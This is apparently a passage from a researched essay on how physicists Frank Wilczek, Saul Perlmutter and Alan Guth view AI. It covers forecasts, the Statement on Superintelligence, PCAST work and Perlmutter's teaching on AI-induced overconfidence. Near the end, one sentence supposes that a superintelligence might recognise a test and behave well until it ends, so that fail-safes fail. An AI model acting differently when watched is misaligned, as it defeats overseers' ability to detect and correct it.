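AI has also made progress on a problem close to Wilczek's work. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons without quarks, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Wilczek's doctoral research started from a related concern. He told Charitos in *Frank Wilczek in Conversation*, an interview for a newsletter of the European physics laboratory CERN, that he had been less interested in the strong force than in whether theories of this type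 were consistent. Physicists feared that the forces in them might grow without limit at short distances. The asymptotic freedom that he and Gross discovered removed that threat, but did not prove that the theory is mathematically well defined.

An AI system supplied that proof 53 years after their discovery. A committee of outside experts accepted it in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it relied on. A second part of the problem remained open. Even so, one would expect such an achievement late in a process lasting "decades, if not centuries", not seven years into it.

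Wilczek's reasoning has held up worst. He based his forecast on hardware, the part of the subject nearest to a physicist's expertise, and hardware turned out to be a poor guide to what software could do. Today's systems have abilities that he had good reason to think were distant, without the substrate he thought was missing. Their chips do not reproduce themselves or grow like brains. Language fits his argument especially badly. He was right that nobody could program it by writing down the rules, but he thought that people acquire it largely by interacting with the world, and language models became fluent mainly by training on enormous quantities of text.

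His lower figure could still prove correct. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AI to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, three decades after Wilczek's talk, assuming it happens this century. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the AI Futures Project is closer to the truth, most of the period of coexistence that Wilczek was counting on will not happen, nor will the gradual moral education that was supposed to take place during it.

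### His later remarks and the 2025 signature

Wilczek reposted the talk on his own website a year later, in July 2020, which suggests he was still content with it. *Publications in the Wall Street Journal (Wilczek's Universe)*, his list of his newspaper columns, includes two on related subjects from 2021, "The Road to Self-Reproducing Machines" and "We Are All Cyborgs". It also includes two pieces on AI for the South China Morning Post, from 30 and 31 October 2024. The timing suggests that the Nobel Prize in Physics prompted them, since John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton had won it three weeks earlier for work on neural networks.

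*Fundamentals of Reality*, The Dr. K Show's summary of a podcast about Wilczek's book *Fundamentals*, lists runaway AI, nuclear war and climate change among the existential risks he discussed, and describes him as cautiously optimistic. The wording is the programme's, so it is not strong evidence of how serious he considered each risk, but it does suggest that his concerns about AI were no longer confined to armies.

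The CERN interview is undated but must be later than ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In it, Wilczek told Charitos that he used ChatGPT every day and that it had changed his life. He said writing had become less lonely, he could move between disciplines more easily, and he felt smarter. He acknowledged that there were dangers and that people could abuse the technology, but called it "a very positive development" overall.

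He also told Charitos that systems like ChatGPT lacked curiosity and did not notice their own mistakes. The second criticism is out of date, since newer models often check and correct their work. Wilczek expected machines to develop real curiosity and some self-awareness eventually, and said that a true milestone would be an AI that invented a game like chess instead of just playing it. He hoped that people would teach such machines to value beauty and symmetry, much as he had earlier hoped that they would learn morality from living among us.

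None of this conflicts with his signing the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The Statement would not restrict ChatGPT, and someone can enjoy today's tools while opposing the creation of a machine that surpasses everyone. His signature also does not show that he had abandoned his forecast, because the Statement gives no date for superintelligence.

The interview does not mention the Statement, so his reasons for signing can only be inferred. AI may have progressed faster than he expected. In 2019 he was relaxed about superhuman machines largely because he thought society would have decades to adapt to them. If he came to doubt that, a prohibition would be a way to regain the time. But he may equally have signed because of the insurance principle he set out in 2014, without changing his mind about the pace. Either way, the Statement does little about the danger he has described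 most often, that of paranoid and heavily armed military machines, because such machines need not be superintelligent.

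## What Perlmutter and Guth have said about AI

Perlmutter has said less about AI than Wilczek has, and has worried about different dangers. He has talked mostly about how AI changes scientific work and how easily it misleads its users. His known remarks date from late 2023 to December 2025. Guth's views on AI are unknown.

### AI as a scientific tool

Perlmutter gave his fullest account of what AI does for physics in *Perspectives on AI from Across the Disciplines*, a collection of short pieces by members of the US national academies. He said that one of the most common uses is to speed up simulations. Researchers train a model to produce an imitation of a slow simulation that runs fast enough for them to search for rare solutions they would otherwise never have considered.

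He expected this to change statistics too. Physicists often estimate uncertainty with Monte Carlo methods, simulating a system many times with random variations to see how widely the results scatter. Faster simulations let them run far more of them. The gain depends on how accurate the imitation is, especially in rare cases, where the model has the fewest examples to learn from.

Perlmutter also used AI to look up other fields' jargon during meetings, so he could join the conversation within seconds. He found it good at explaining what each column of an unfamiliar dataset meant. In a magazine interview with Galvin, *This Is Also a Time of Great Possibility and Great Capability* (2024), he added that he now programmed in languages he would not have bothered with before.

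He was less sure that AI could supply new ideas, for instance by reading many papers and pointing out what was missing. He worried about a feedback loop in which new models train on material that people produced with the help of older ones.

### The comparison with car brakes

When Galvin asked what concerned him about AI in science, Perlmutter said he had the same concerns about automating anything. Engineers put a great deal of work into making a car's brakes safe, and he said that people had not always done the same for automation. He wanted them to ask how the automation could go wrong, what would show that it had started to, what fail-safes would catch the problem, and whether they had the right fallbacks.

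A model that astronomers use to pick out exploding stars from thousands of images might overlook an unusual kind of explosion. The astronomers could test for this by planting fake explosions in the images and counting how many the model finds. They could also look through a sample of the rejected images for real explosions, and keep their older software in case the model proved unreliable.

These are sensible questions, but they are harder to answer for AI than for brakes. Engineers know most of the ways a brake can fail at its one job, whereas people use a language model for many jobs, and its wrong answers can look just like its right ones.

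Another of Perlmutter's remarks to Galvin bears on AI, although he was talking about ordinary scientific software. He had pushed for cosmologists to share their programs, and found that the effort was almost too successful. Once everyone uses the same program, its bugs are much harder to find because there are no competing programs to compare it with. The same could happen in a field where most researchers rely on the same few AI models.

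### His work on official advice

Perlmutter served on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and executives who advised President Biden. PCAST (2023) listed him in its working group on generative AI, led by the mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene. *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said at the time that the group did not seem to be specifically about existential risk.

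In October 2023 Biden asked the council to report on how AI could help research on major social and global problems. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) names Perlmutter among the ten members of the working group that helped prepare it. The council predicted that AI would "fundamentally transform the way we do science", and recommended wider access to computing resources and federal data, as well as standards for responsible use. The risks listed in the report's summary include misleading results, biased training data, heavy energy use and malicious users.

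That list does not include losing control of a superintelligence, but the omission is weak evidence of Perlmutter's own views. Biden had asked the council about research and had asked other bodies to study AI's wider effects, including those on national security and employment.

Perlmutter also co-wrote Blau, Cerf and colleagues' *Protecting Scientific Integrity in an Age of Generative AI*, an editorial published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2024. His 23 co-authors included Marcia McNutt, the academy's president, Vinton Cerf, who helped to design the internet, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Others came from law, ethics and the social sciences. The academy had convened the group with two Annenberg organisations, as Korsen (2024) explained in *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity*. The group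 met online in November 2023 and at the Sunnylands estate in California the following February, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI in Research Recommendations Released by Experts Convened by NAS-APPC-Sunnylands*.

The editorial set out five principles:

- Transparent disclosure and attribution. Researchers should state which AI tools and settings they used, and distinguish what came from people from what came from machines.
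- Verification. Researchers are accountable for the accuracy of whatever they draw from a model. Where nobody can verify an output, developers should make the model indicate how confident it is.
- Documentation of AI-generated data. Researchers should label such data so that nobody mistakes it for observations of the real world.
- Ethics and equity. Researchers and developers should reduce the risk of harm, respect privacy and correct biases, and policymakers should join them in widening access to AI tools.
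- Monitoring, oversight and public engagement. Scientists should keep studying how AI affects research, and should involve the public.

Blau and colleagues also wanted careful human oversight wherever AI plays a part in decisions about peer review, careers or funding. They proposed that the National Academies set up a strategic council to keep the guidance up to date.

It is not known which parts of the editorial Perlmutter wrote. One passage asks developers to watch for problems when they train new models on computer-generated content. He raised the same concern at the group's meetings, but other members may have shared it. His name on the editorial is good evidence that he supported its principles, which apply to how research is conducted and leave open how powerful AI should become.

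### The illusion of understanding

Perlmutter's most distinctive concern is how AI could affect people's thinking. When the council discussed its report in April 2024, he warned that AI could make people "armed but dangerous", according to the minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024). He worried that someone could produce what looked like a real analysis but answer the wrong question, or fall into mental traps that graduate students take years to learn to avoid.

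Perlmutter thought teaching could help. He told the council that educators had started to design courses in which students solve a problem with AI and then discover the traps they fell into. That July, at the meeting in Germany where he signed the Mainau Declaration, he said he has his own students analyze ChatGPT's answers to see why they fall short of scientific thinking, as Times Higher Education reported in *ChatGPT essays show students how not to think* (2024).

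The students were taking Sense and Sensibility and Science, a Berkeley course on critical thinking. The course was the basis for *Third Millennium Thinking* (2024), which Perlmutter wrote with the philosopher John Campbell and the social psychologist Robert MacCoun. According to Closer to Truth's profile of Perlmutter, the course now has a high school version.

He returned to the subject in December 2025 on *In Good Company*, a podcast presented by Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Khan's *Nobel Laureate Discusses Artificial Intelligence's Role in Critical Thinking Education* (2025) reports Perlmutter as saying that AI can make students think they have learned the basics before they have, so they may rely on it too soon. He also complained that current AI is very good at sounding overconfident, and that people may accept its answers because they appear in type on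 a screen. His course covers 24 concepts, and he had asked students how AI could help them apply each one and how each one could help them notice when AI was misleading them.

Khan's post is a second-hand account drafted with AI tools, though people checked it. Its main points are supported by Briefly's *A Nobel Prize-winning physicist explains how to use AI*, a digest of a Business Insider article. The digest also quotes Perlmutter as saying that AI can often help people find the information they need once they know different ways to think about a problem. AI may have been only a small part of the conversation, since Norges Bank Investment Management's description of the episode emphasizes doubt and productive disagreement without mentioning AI.

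In the interview, Perlmutter compared the worry about AI to earlier worries about calculators. The comparison is a little too kind to AI, because a calculator reliably answers the question someone types in, whereas a language model can give a wrong answer, or a polished answer to a badly chosen question. That makes it more important for students to learn the basics first. Experiments are needed to find out how often AI creates a false sense of understanding, and the published accounts of his remarks do not cite any.

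His advice resembles a habit that physicists adopted fairly recently. Perlmutter told Galvin that particle physicists had found signs of confirmation bias in their own measurements. They tended to stop looking for errors once they got the result they expected, so a mistake that produced that result could survive. The remedy is blind analysis, in which researchers hide the result from themselves while they look for errors. For example, a computer can add a secret number to the result, which the researchers remove only after they have finished checking their instruments and code. Until then, they don't know whether a correction moves the result closer to what they expected.

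Perlmutter's career shows why this matters. His team set out to measure how much the universe's expansion was slowing and found that it was speeding up. Researchers who stopped checking as soon as they saw a slowdown could have missed the discovery.

He was talking about physics, but people who use chatbots have the same weakness. A fluent answer that fits what they already believe gives them little reason to keep checking. They can use part of the method by working out a rough answer first, or by deciding in advance what a good answer would have to explain, though neither precaution will catch an error that nobody thinks to look for.

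Perlmutter was still being recognized for this teaching in 2026, when he won the Sagan Prize. In its announcement of the prize, Wonderfest praised his work on critical thinking but did not mention AI.

### How his concerns compare with FLI's

Perlmutter and FLI agree that people should build in safeguards before something goes wrong. Jamieson and McNutt, two of his co-authors on the editorial, discussed it in their chapter *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science* alongside FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training and the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of an FLI conference. They saw widespread agreement that people must oversee AI, though they noted that some readers had found the letter's language overblown. Perlmutter did not write that chapter, so it is not evidence of what he thought of the letter.

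The main difference is that FLI fears losing control to a superintelligence, and Perlmutter does not express this fear in his published remarks. His questions about automation also work best for systems that fail by accident, such as brakes. A superintelligence might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, in which case the usual indicators would not reveal the problem and the fail-safes might come too late.

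Perlmutter's questions are compatible with FLI's position but don't imply it. Someone who shares FLI's fear could use them to argue for a prohibition, on the grounds that nobody should build a machine without a known fail-safe, but someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could ask the same questions about a hospital's scheduling software.

Briefly's digest says, in a journalist's paraphrase, that Perlmutter considers AI's biggest danger to be psychological. That view would put him at odds with FLI, but the journalist may have been the one who ranked this danger first.

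He is generally hopeful. He told Galvin that he would not be very worried about the world's huge problems if society could at least partly heal its divisions. He wanted the Doomsday Clock, which counts the "minutes to midnight", to have a companion that counted the minutes to noon. He was commenting on the state of the world, not making a forecast about AI. He does not mention FLI in any of the remarks described here, so we cannot tell from them what he thinks of its policies.

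### Guth

Guth's position on AI is even harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute's profile of him covers only his cosmology. He did not mention AI in Scientific American's interview *Alan Guth*, in which he worried about federal funding for science, called Donald Trump's talk of a "climate hoax" absurd and advised young physicists to stay in the field only if they love it.

He was willing to speak bluntly about politics in the interview. He could have raised AI when the interviewer asked what needed to change in American science, but the question wasn't about threats to humanity, and the magazine cut the interview for length.

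Guth's interview does not show whether he agreed with FLI about AI, disagreed, or had never formed a firm view. Perlmutter spoke about AI largely because he sat on committees that dealt with it and taught a course it was relevant to. Guth may have had no similar occasion to discuss AI, or he may have done so without leaving a published record.
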